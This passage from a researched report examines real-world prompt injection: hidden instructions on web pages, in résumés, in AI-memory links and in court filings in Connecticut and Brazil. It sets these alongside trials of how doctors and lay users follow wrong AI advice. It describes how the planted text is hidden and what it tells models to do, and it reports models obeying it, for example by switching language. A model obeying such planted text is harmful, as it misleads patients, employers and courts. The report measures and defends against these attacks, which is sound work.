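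The researchers also checked how old the instructions were by looking up earlier copies of the affected Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Among pages with an archived copy, 93.1% already had an instruction three months before October 2025, 77.3% six months before and 65.8% a year before. These figures exaggerate how long a typical instruction lasts, because the sample leaves out any that appeared and were removed before October.

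When Khodayari and colleagues reopened the October pages in January 2026, they could no longer find 34% (1,583) of the 4,608 instructions that had been in ordinary page elements. Some were in job listings that had since closed. Some sites may also have hidden the text from the researchers' automated browser. The check did not cover instructions in headers, which may last longer.

### How page format affects obedience

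Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether these instructions work. They chose 100 different ones and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four formats, which made 5,200 trials. The researchers read every answer to see whether the model had followed the instruction instead of summarising the page.

| Format | Model followed the instruction | Model failed to produce a usable answer |
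|---|---|---|
| Plain text extracted from the page | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML, the page's code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text was the riskiest format, probably because extraction removes the HTML signs that a passage was hidden, such as a font size of zero or comment tags. Without them, the passage looks like any other text on the page. The shop's page in the Tarvoxil example reached the model as plain text.

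HTML and full responses are much longer, and the models often failed because the page did not fit into their context windows. A model that fails to answer cannot follow an instruction, so these failures make the longer formats look safer than they are. But the failures do not explain most of the difference, because excluding them raises the rate for HTML only from 1.1% to about 1.4%.

The 3.9% for plain text could also be too low for instructions that a model does read, because extracted text leaves out headers. If any of the 100 instructions came from a header, the model never saw it in that format.

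Small models were the easiest to influence and followed 8.0% of the instructions in plain text. The commercial models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, pointed out the injection in 25.1% of their answers. In six trials, a model identified the instruction but still followed it, for example by switching to German.

These rates are far below the 94.4% in Lee and colleagues' medical dialogues, probably in part because most instructions on the web are stock phrases aimed at any AI system that reads the page.

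The two measurements together give a rough estimate. If an assistant read five pages for each question, picked at random from the archive and supplied as plain text, about 40 questions in a million would bring up a page with an instruction. The assistant would obey the instruction in one or two of those 40 cases, and most of the resulting answers would contain obvious nonsense.

Real assistants don't pick pages at random, however. Khodayari and colleagues found fewer injections on the 10,000 most popular sites, which probably supply a large share of search results, so the average risk may be even lower. The risk could be far higher for a rare subject. If the shop's page is one of only four that mention Tarvoxil, an assistant may read it every time someone asks about the drug, even though one page would barely affect a count of the whole web.

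### Hidden text in résumés

Employers increasingly use language models to sort job applications, which gives applicants a reason to write for the model as well as the recruiter. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ. Software searched the résumés for text that a person could not see, such as white letters on a white page, and GPT-5 then judged whether each passage was an attempt to manipulate the screening. It flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%.

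Coverage of the study has often misreported it as finding that 1% of résumés contain hidden instructions. The Duke University announcement, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), uses that wording. But more than 90% of the flagged résumés contained hidden content, usually lists of skills, without any instruction to the AI system. The percentages that Zhang and colleagues give for their two sets of résumés imply that about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained an instruction such as "Hire Me".

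A hidden list of skills can still mislead a screening system, as the false sentence about Tarvoxil could mislead an assistant. Hiding skills is also an old practice. The detector flagged between 0.6% and 0.8% of résumés from 2019 to 2023, and at first the applicants were probably trying to fool ordinary keyword searches. Zhang and colleagues suggest that hidden skills remain popular because many systems sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education before they score it. This sorting keeps an added skill but may drop a command.

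The study also shows that the number of manipulated résumés can rise while the rate falls. Kingery reports that the number rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. Over roughly the same period, the rate in hireEZ's matching system fell from about 1.5% to 1.0%. If both figures are right, the system was handling around ten times as many résumés by the end, and a recruiter would have more manipulated ones to deal with despite the lower rate.

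Zhang and colleagues call their 1% a conservative lower bound, but the evidence for that is weak, and the true rate could be slightly below 1% or well above it. Their manual checks suggest that about 14% of the flagged résumés were false alarms, which would reduce the rate to roughly 0.9%. They also read 100 résumés that two different detectors had passed and found no hidden text. But even if 1% of the passed résumés did contain hidden text, a sample of 100 would include none of them more than a third of the time, and counting those missed résumés would nearly double the total.

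Applicants who hide text in their résumés hope to get an interview, but others may not know the text is there. Tianlong Chen, who co-wrote the study, says in Kingery's article that applicants may have used templates that already contained it. The researchers did not test whether the text affected anyone's chances, partly to avoid harming applicants.

Controlled experiments suggest that any advantage from adding self-promoting text to a résumé depends on how many applicants do it. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied text of this kind that adds no qualifications in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*. *ResumeShield* (2026), in a review of research on résumé screening, reports that such text improved an applicant's ranking when the candidates were similar and few of them used it, but that the advantage collapsed once its use became widespread.

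### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that some companies were also using these links to tell the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future conversations.

Microsoft's researchers reviewed 60 days of links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies. The companies were all real businesses, in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law. Microsoft traced the practice to ready-made tools that promise website owners "presence in AI memory".

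A company whose name is saved in an assistant's memory could be recommended and cited long after the visitor clicked the button. The most aggressive prompts contained instructions to save whole paragraphs of marketing copy. Unlike the injections in the altered medical questions, the added request appears in the assistant's input field, where an attentive visitor could read it.

Microsoft does not report how many people clicked the links or how many assistants saved the notes. It says only that success varied between assistants and over time, and that its own Copilot no longer showed some behaviours that people had reported earlier. The experiments on assistant memory by Pulipaka and colleagues tested other attacks, so they don't provide these numbers either. Microsoft illustrates the danger with a fictional example in which a finance chief signs a contract worth millions with a supplier on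 a manipulated assistant's advice.

The count of 31 companies also can't be converted into a rate, because Microsoft does not say how many links it reviewed. It looked at links in email, so it would have missed a button that nobody had emailed. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, misreports the count as more than 50 companies, which seems to be the number of prompts.

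### What the searches miss and wrongly include

Searching for phrases known from prompt injections turns up many harmless passages. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) ran such a search on a month of posts from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss problems. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text by project owners, 123 matches remained, 116 of which were false alarms. Many of the false alarms were ordinary English or security discussions that quoted an attack.

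Nakibly and Babo then searched 142.7 million posts for hidden text, whatever its wording. About 4.9 million contained some, but only 2,281 had hidden text that addressed AI systems (16 per million). Two thirds of these were notes that projects had left for their own AI agents. Just 43 were attacks on somebody else's agent, or one in 3.3 million posts. When they replayed the 43 attacks on five models, one small model carried out 19% of them.

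Nakibly and Babo compare their figure of 16 per million with about 13 per million pages on the open web. The web figure matches the result of dividing all 15,387 instructions collected by Khodayari and colleagues by 1.2 billion Common Crawl pages. But 3,312 of those instructions came from outside Common Crawl, and excluding them gives ten per million pages.

Searches also miss an unknown number of instructions. Khodayari and colleagues could not detect instructions in images, and their search phrases could miss instructions that were unusually worded or in other languages. A site can also recognise an AI agent and show it a page that it doesn't show to people or Common Crawl. Well-hidden instructions are therefore less likely to be counted. Phrase searches also can't identify pages that state falsehoods without giving instructions.

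Many of the figures come from companies that sell protection or hiring software and benefit if customers think the threat is large. Forcepoint, a security company, published its findings in the same week as Google. According to Help Net Security, Forcepoint found instructions to make a PayPal payment and to send money to a donation link. These cases show that somebody has tried to use AI agents for fraud, but without the number of pages searched, they don't show how common such attempts are. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

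The hiring company Greenhouse estimates that 1% of applications contain "resume hacks", The Independent reports. This is only weak support for the hireEZ figure, because both numbers include more than instructions to AI systems and both companies sell screening tools. HireEZ has also built the study's detectors into its products.

A count can still be accurate when the people who made it have a commercial interest. Nakibly and Babo work for Radware, another security company, yet they found that attacks were rare, and they published their tool and every finding so that others can check them. The résumé study is harder to check because the résumés are private, although its detection software has been released.

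A count of hidden instructions, however accurate, does not show how many of them work. In about 40,000 trials for *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) asked models to grade papers containing hidden instructions, which some researchers have also put in preprints. The instructions had a negligible effect on most of the leading models, but Gemini 3 Pro was vulnerable to some long ones and the older GPT-4o mini was highly susceptible.

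People may also reject the software's recommendations. Kingery reports that a person makes every final screening decision at hireEZ. An applicant whose hidden list of skills raised her score would still have to convince a recruiter, who would see only the visible résumé and the score.

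## Trials of how people respond to wrong AI advice

Researchers measure how often people act on wrong AI advice by showing it to them and recording their decisions. Many of these trials give doctors vignettes, which are short written descriptions of patients, because the researchers know the correct diagnosis and no real patient can be harmed.

### Doctors with training in AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, run from June to August 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to judge a model's output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as ordinary reference sources. Half the doctors saw the model's original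 recommendations, while the other half saw a set in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six.

Three physicians then graded the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. The reasoning score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them and the proposed next steps. The researchers also measured how often a doctor's first-choice diagnosis was correct.

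| Outcome | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model, so they don't equal the simple gaps between the groups, which are 11.6 and 14.4 points.

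These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the recommendations in the error group were right. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the whole loss came from the other three and would be twice as large on those cases, at 28 points for reasoning and about 37 for the first-choice diagnosis. This estimate would be too high if doctors who noticed an error also began to doubt the correct recommendations.

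Using ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of the doctors in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research. Some doctors in the error group may therefore never have seen an error, which would make the group's average loss smaller than the loss among doctors who saw one.

The trial was small. Its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, but the results cover only 44. If the other six dropped out for reasons related to their performance, the two groups may have been less alike than random assignment would normally make them.

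Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, that every participant had taken the course, so the trial could not compare trained doctors with untrained ones. The course may still have helped, since untrained doctors might have done even worse.

### Experience and reliance on wrong suggestions

An earlier experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), tested whether experience protects doctors from wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what care a patient needs next. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, which made the system look reliable. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

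The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category. The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
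| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

All three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists did much better than the others but still chose the wrong category more than half the time. The inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that made a mammogram look more worrying than it was. Such a mistake is more likely to lead to an unnecessary test than to a missed cancer.

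The 45.5% figure for very experienced radiologists is imprecise because it comes from only five people, who each saw 12 wrong suggestions. Given how much their scores varied, a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 34% to 57%.

Sánchez considers this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias but warns against applying the numbers to routine screening. The simulated system was wrong in 30% of test cases, far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

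An AI system can also mislead a doctor by failing to flag something. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it is still the closest human evidence on the kind of attack that Clusmann and colleagues tried, in which they added injected text to images of cancer instructing a model to report a healthy organ.

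People also follow wrong advice from other people. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers gave doctors the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The doctors' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Wrong advice may therefore be no more persuasive from a chatbot than from a colleague, although one chatbot can advise far more people.

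### Explanations and accuracy cues

A model's explanation gives a doctor more to check, but a fluent explanation could also make a wrong answer more convincing. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases, which included CT or MRI images, and typed the diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

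The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group had no AI advice. The other three saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes or add any.

In the table, a radiologist "followed" GPT-4 if their diagnosis matched GPT-4's. When GPT-4 gave a list, the radiologist's diagnosis had to match the first item. The ranges show how the rate depended on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct.

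| Format of advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| List of five | 65% (first item) | +2.5 points (not significant) | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

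Radiologists who saw the list of five options were much more likely to agree with a wrong first option. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list can look complete, so doctors stop thinking of other options.

Spitzer and colleagues also conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors catch a model's errors. The table shows this benefit only in comparison with the list, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often when they saw the reasoning (30.4%) as when they saw a single diagnosis (25.0% to 30.6%).

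Part of the benefit from step-by-step reasoning may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned in steps. When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning. But this comparison left out the cases where the format could have made the most difference.

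The rates for wrong advice are based on few cases. GPT-4 was wrong in four of the 20 cases when it reasoned in steps, five when it gave a single diagnosis and seven when it gave a list. Some of the difference between formats could come from which cases it got wrong.

Another approach is to tell doctors how far to trust each recommendation. The follow-up to the trial in Pakistan, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested this with 72 doctors who had also had AI training. They diagnosed six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each, but three of the recommendations again contained deliberate errors.

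Half the trial's design was the same as before, but every doctor could see the errors and only one group received a warning cue. The cue showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating for each recommendation, given as a number and a traffic-light colour. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families. Doctors with the cue scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those without it (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

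A gain of 7.6 points would recover about 54% of the 14.0 points that doctors lost in the first trial. This comparison is rough because the second trial used a newer model and different doctors, and it had no group with error-free advice against which to measure the loss. Even if the loss was again 14.0 points, the confidence interval for the gain would allow a recovery of anywhere from 10% to 99%.

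The trial also can't show which part of the cue helped. The traffic light depends on the other models detecting a bad recommendation, which may be easier when researchers have altered only ChatGPT's text. If a false web page caused the same error in all the models, the light could be green for a wrong answer.

### People without medical training

Doctors can check a chatbot's advice against what they already know, but patients often have little to check it against. This matters because more than 230 million people use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice each week, according to an OpenAI figure cited in *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), a journal editorial.

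*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could answer questions or say that they didn't know. Some had access to AI advice that was usually wrong, and the rest had no AI. Those with AI almost never said "I don't know". When there was no reward for accuracy, they answered more questions than the people without AI but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers they would have got right alone. They also reported more confidence.

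When the researchers rewarded accuracy, participants asked the AI less often, said "I don't know" somewhat more and gave more correct answers. But they still admitted ignorance far less often than people who had no AI, whether they had to ask for the advice or it appeared automatically. The advice in these experiments was wrong much more often than a normal chatbot's, so the fall in correct answers doesn't apply to everyday use. The tendency to answer instead of admitting ignorance may matter more, because a patient who realises he doesn't know something is more likely to ask a pharmacist.

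People also seem to check less when they search with a language model. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues in which people researched products using either a language-model search tool or an ordinary search engine. Those with the language model tended to accept the first answer, even in difficult tasks where accuracy was low. According to a table of earlier studies in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), the products were cars, and the tool sometimes gave incorrect information about them.

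*The Decision to Verify* reports a similar result for health questions. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, people with access to AI answers checked facts less and did worse on medical questions. The paper also notes that controlled experiments generally find similar average accuracy for language models and web search. If a model is usually right, average accuracy can be high even when people fail to notice its errors. In another study the paper describes, some participants thought a chatbot was more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

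Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people to judge 15 pieces of chatbot advice about common health problems, five of which were inaccurate. The share of participants who judged the inaccurate advice to be accurate ranged from 11.3% for heartburn to 35.7% for a headache with disturbed vision, and was 27.0% for chest pain. Across the five, participants judged the advice accurate in 22.6% of judgements and were neutral in another 19.5%. They also rejected accurate advice in 13.6% of judgements.

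People's trust in the advice was not significantly associated with their age or their confidence in understanding health information. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion, and it made little difference whether the advice sounded confident or hesitant.

This was a survey, not a randomised trial. Everyone saw the same 15 scenarios, and the accuracy, tone and disclaimers did not vary independently, so the survey can't isolate the effect of any of them. Denecke and Gabarron decided which advice was inaccurate without asking a clinician to check. Participants reported only what they thought and intended to do. Asking them directly whether each answer was accurate may have made them more suspicious than someone who wants to know what to do about a headache.

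People may be less suspicious of AI advice when nobody mentions that it could be wrong. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants could not reliably distinguish AI answers from doctors' answers, and they rated even low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors'. Patients who rate an answer this highly are less likely to look for a second source, though the ratings do not prove that anyone would follow the advice.

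### Comparisons with people who have no AI

Most of the trials with doctors compare wrong advice with right advice. This comparison can show what tampering changes if the model would otherwise have been right, but it does not show whether people would do better without AI. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists scored 82.3% with right suggestions and 45.5% with wrong ones. The 36.8-point drop combines the harm from wrong suggestions with any help from right ones, and a very experienced radiologist working alone might have scored somewhere in between.

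A short calculation shows why this matters. Let R be the share of decisions that people get right after correct advice, W the share they get right after wrong advice, and A the share they get right alone. If the advice is wrong in a share e of cases, AI improves the average when

(1 − e) × R + e × W > A, or equivalently e < (R − A) ÷ (R − W).

If the very experienced radiologists scored 75% alone (an invented figure), the AI's error rate could reach (82.3 − 75) ÷ 36.8, or about 20%, before its advice lowered their average. An AI system that was wrong in 5% of cases would raise their average, even though their accuracy would fall sharply in those cases. An attacker who changed one answer in 1,000 would barely affect the average but could still harm the patients in the changed cases.

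Trials that include people without AI have had mixed results. The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did better than those with no AI, even though GPT-4 made mistakes. In Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), 50 doctors worked through vignettes using ordinary resources, with or without GPT-4. Sánchez gives the median scores as 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 scored 92% by itself, so the doctors gained little from a model that outperformed them. Doctors can therefore lose accuracy by rejecting good advice as well as by accepting bad advice.

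Wrong advice can also lead people to make worse decisions than they would have made alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations made diagnoses significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured both the benefit of AI and the effect of its errors. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The researchers chose difficult cases and randomly decided for each consultation whether the doctor would see an AI system's suggestions. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, which included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it.

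The system also produced suggestions in the background when doctors could not see them, which let the researchers count how often doctors made the same mistake as the AI without its influence. When the system's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 38.8% of consultations where the suggestion was hidden and 55.8% where it was visible. The difference of about 17 percentage points was not statistically significant (P = 0.09).

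The 38.8% also affects how to read other studies. Doctors and models can independently make the same mistakes on cases that both find difficult. Some of the radiologists who "followed" GPT-4's wrong diagnoses might have given those diagnoses anyway, so the rates in that study probably overstate how often GPT-4 misled them.

The doctors in the Spanish study could not look anything up, so the comparison with unassisted doctors may favour AI more than it would in ordinary practice. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the AI system.

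### Researchers' errors and tampered answers

None of these trials used answers that a prompt injection or bad training data had changed. In both trials with doctors trained in AI, researchers put the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, and in the mammography experiment they simulated the whole system. In the study of explanations, GPT-4 made its own mistakes. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a study with lay users, also used answers from a real AI system, some of them slightly changed. Any conclusion about how people respond to answers corrupted by prompt injection or bad training data is therefore an inference.

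The inference is reasonable because people respond to what they read and usually can't see what caused it. If a hidden line on the shop's page makes an assistant describe Tarvoxil as safe, the man taking blood-pressure tablets reads the same sentence he would have read if a researcher had written it.

The trials are weaker evidence about tampered answers that look different from the errors they tested. Many hidden instructions on the web are meant to produce nonsense, which a reader would notice. A more skilled attacker could make a wrong answer harder to doubt by adding invented evidence, as Lee and colleagues did in some of their attacks on medical chatbots. The trials with doctors do not show how much more persuasive a fake guideline or meta-analysis would make a wrong answer.

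The trials also contained far more errors than people normally expect from a chatbot. Someone who has had months of good answers may trust the next one more than a doctor who has just seen two bad recommendations, so the trials may understate the danger. But a doctor with a real patient has more reason to be careful, and can order a test or ask a colleague. The experiments that rewarded accuracy suggest that higher stakes reduce reliance on wrong advice without eliminating it. Nobody has measured the net effect of these differences when answers have been tampered with.

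### An illustration with assumed inputs

A simple formula connects the trials with the earlier steps between an untrusted text and a decision:

Extra wrong decisions = queries × share exposed × share of outputs changed × added error rate when advice is wrong.

"Changed" means the bad text makes an answer wrong when it would otherwise have been right. The example below is an illustration, not a forecast.

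| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1,000,000 | A convenient round number |
| Share exposed | 0.1% | A guess |
| Share of exposed outputs changed | 20% | A guess |
| Added error rate when advice is wrong | 36.8 percentage points | The very experienced radiologists studied by Dratsch and colleagues |

With these inputs, 1,000 queries are exposed and 200 receive a changed answer. Multiplying 200 by 0.368 gives about 74 extra wrong decisions.

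Only the last input is a measurement, and it comes from five radiologists reading mammograms, not from patients asking a chatbot about medicines. Using other trial results would change the total, but not enormously. With the 59.9-point drop among inexperienced radiologists, the total would be about 120 wrong decisions, and with the 17-point difference in the Spanish simulation, it would be 34.

The total depends much more on the two guesses, which are the share of queries exposed and the share of those answers the text changes. If only 0.01% of queries were exposed and the text changed 2% of those answers, there would be less than one wrong decision. If 1% were exposed and the text changed 60%, there would be about 2,200. The earlier rough estimate for randomly chosen web pages, with 40 exposed questions in a million and models following 3.9% of the instructions, would give about 0.6 wrong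 decisions even if every instruction were meant to mislead.

If each of the 230 million people who use ChatGPT for health advice asked one question a week, the original assumptions would imply about 17,000 extra wrong decisions a week. The large number of users doesn't make this estimate more reliable, because the total would be wrong by the same factor as the guesses behind it.

The average can also hide a serious risk to a small group. Suppose all 1,000 exposed queries are about Tarvoxil because the shop's page appears whenever someone asks about the drug. The 74 wrong decisions would be only 0.007% of all queries, but 7.4% of the people who asked about Tarvoxil would make a wrong decision because of that page.

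## Cases in courts, peer review and consumer search

The estimate of extra wrong decisions depends on guesses about how often planted text reaches a model and changes its answer. Real cases can show whether planted text has caused wrong decisions, but only with evidence that a model read the text, that the text changed its output and that somebody acted on that output. Most known cases lack evidence of at least one of these.

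| Case | Did a model read the planted text? | Did the output change? | Did anyone act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit in Connecticut, 2026 | Only in a journalist's test | No sign of it | No |
| Labour case in Parauapebas, Brazil, 2026 | No, software blocked it | No | No |
| Vincent, a legal assistant, 2025 | Yes, in a security test | Yes | No known victim |
| Preprints with hidden prompts, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
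| Reviews for the ICML conference, 2026 | Yes | Yes, but only by adding harmless phrases | Yes, reviewers submitted the text |
| False phone number for a cruise line, 2025 | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Fraudulent cryptocurrency service, 2024 | Probably | Probably | Yes |

### The Connecticut lawsuit

In October 2025, Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued the New York Bariatric Group, a weight-loss surgery practice, alleging privacy violations and discrimination. The following July, Elliott filed a motion with tiny white text hidden in it. According to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, the text instructed any AI model that reviewed the document to agree with it.

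Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings, so no model at the court read the instruction. Someone working for the court noticed that the document had more white space than Elliott's other filings. The judge, Walter Spader Jr., denied the motion after reading a printed copy, according to a summary of his decision on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles.

Spader punished the attempt anyway. He compared the hidden text to a private message to the judge, which is improper because the other side cannot see it or reply. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes Spader's conclusion that "the wrong lies in the attempt". Elliott had also kept hiding messages, including a link to a SpongeBob SquarePants clip, after the court warned against it. Spader withdrew Elliott's permission to file documents electronically but let the lawsuit continue.

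In June 2026, Connecticut adopted a rule that people who use AI to prepare filings must check what it produces. Spader pointed out that such a rule does not cover people who tamper with the text that someone else's AI will process. He found no American decision on the question, so he cited the Parauapebas ruling, which he translated with Google's Gemini. That ruling quotes the hidden instruction in full, so Gemini probably processed it, though Berman mentions no effect on the translation.

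404 Media gave Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked it to decide the case. ChatGPT ruled against the motion. When the journalists asked whether the document contained a prompt injection, ChatGPT replied that it had noticed one and ignored it.

This is weak evidence that ChatGPT resists such instructions. 404 Media describes one attempt, with no comparison run without the hidden text, so the text could have made ChatGPT's reasoning more favourable to Elliott without changing the result. A model's explanation of its answer is also unreliable evidence of what influenced that answer. 404 Media does not report that ChatGPT mentioned the hidden text before anyone asked, so a lawyer who wanted only a summary might not have learned about it.

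Elliott told 404 Media that the text was an "audit" with only two possible outcomes. Either the court had no AI and nothing would happen, or an AI system would read the text and so reveal that the court was using one. A third possibility was that the system followed the instruction and somebody at the court trusted its answer. An audit also does not require an instruction to side with the plaintiff, since a request to include an unusual word would reveal AI use just as well. Spader did not find the explanation credible.

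### The Parauapebas ruling

In Parauapebas, in northern Brazil, two lawyers represented a machine and tractor operator who was suing his former employer, a farm, for overtime and other payments. They put an instruction to AI systems in white text in the document that opened the case. According to TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem*, the instruction was to contest the claim superficially and leave the documents unchallenged, whatever other command the systems received.

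Brazil's labour courts, unlike Connecticut's, use AI on filings. Their system, Galileu, helps judges and staff analyse documents and draft decisions. The AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026) translates a statement from the regional court that developed the system. The court says that Galileu detected hidden text in a petition, alerted its user and kept the text out of further processing, and that the judge then examined the text himself before deciding what to do.

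The developer has an interest in showing that its tool works, but TNOnline attributes the same account to the ruling. In *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, Sagin, who chairs the AI committee of the Mato Grosso bar association, gives the judge more of the credit for the discovery. He also doubts that Brazilian courts' systems generally filter out hidden text, and thinks they depend mainly on people reviewing the output. The case does not show how well the model behind Galileu resists injected instructions, because the software blocked this one before it reached the model.

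O Liberal's *OAB do Pará suspende advogadas que usaram 'código invisível' para enganar IA* reports that the lawyers said the text was meant for opposing lawyers who might use AI to write the farm's defence. They described it as a way to protect their client from AI. The wording supports their account of the target, since in Brazilian procedure it is the defendant who contests a claim. The judge thought the text could also have corrupted a draft of his own decision.

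The farm never filed a defence, so the instruction had no reply to weaken. The worker won part of his claim, but nothing suggests that the hidden text helped him.

The judge still fined the lawyers R$84,250 (about US$16,000), 10% of the amount at stake and half the legal maximum. He reasoned that the offence was complete once the lawyers filed the hidden text, whether or not it worked. Brazilian law normally leaves disciplining lawyers to the bar, but he held that this protection did not cover sabotage of the court's systems. The bar association suspended both lawyers for 30 days. They denied acting in bad faith and said they would appeal.

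### Other Brazilian cases

Several more cases followed in 2026. In June, an appeal judge in Paraíba refused to suspend fines of R$32,800 against a lawyer, according to PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026). Rondônia Dinâmica (2026) reports that the bar association in Rondônia suspended a lawyer under investigation for hidden commands.

*Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* (Macia, 2026) reports that in September two justices of Brazil's Supreme Court, Cristiano Zanin and Alexandre de Moraes, voted to fine a lawyer who had admitted using prompt injection and said that "anguish" drove him to it. Zanin denied using AI for his votes. A few days later, *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (Maia, 2026) reported that Moraes had fined a lawyer R$5,000 for using prompt injection. That lawyer's client faced charges over the attacks of 8 January 2023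 on Brazil's government buildings.

These reports describe attempts and punishments, but they don't identify a court decision that changed because of hidden text. The most likely place to find one is the Superior Court of Justice, a separate court that hears appeals from across the country. GZH's *STJ abre investigação sobre manipulação de inteligência artificial em processos* (2026) reports that in May a group of lawyers told four of the court's justices about 11 criminal cases, all of which the court had already decided, with signs of hidden commands.

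The court's president, Herman Benjamin, said its AI system, STJ Logos, has specific commands that block such tricks. The court also opened an investigation. Correio Braziliense's *STJ abre investigação sobre fraude para manipular IA da corte* (2026) reports the court's claim that security layers had neutralised the attempts. If that is right, the 11 decisions were unaffected, but the court is assessing its own software.

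### A false login screen in a legal assistant

In December 2025, researchers at the security company PromptArmor attacked Vincent, an AI assistant on the legal research platform vLex, according to an article by the law firm Jones Walker on Mondaq. More than 200,000 law firms, bar associations and governments use vLex.

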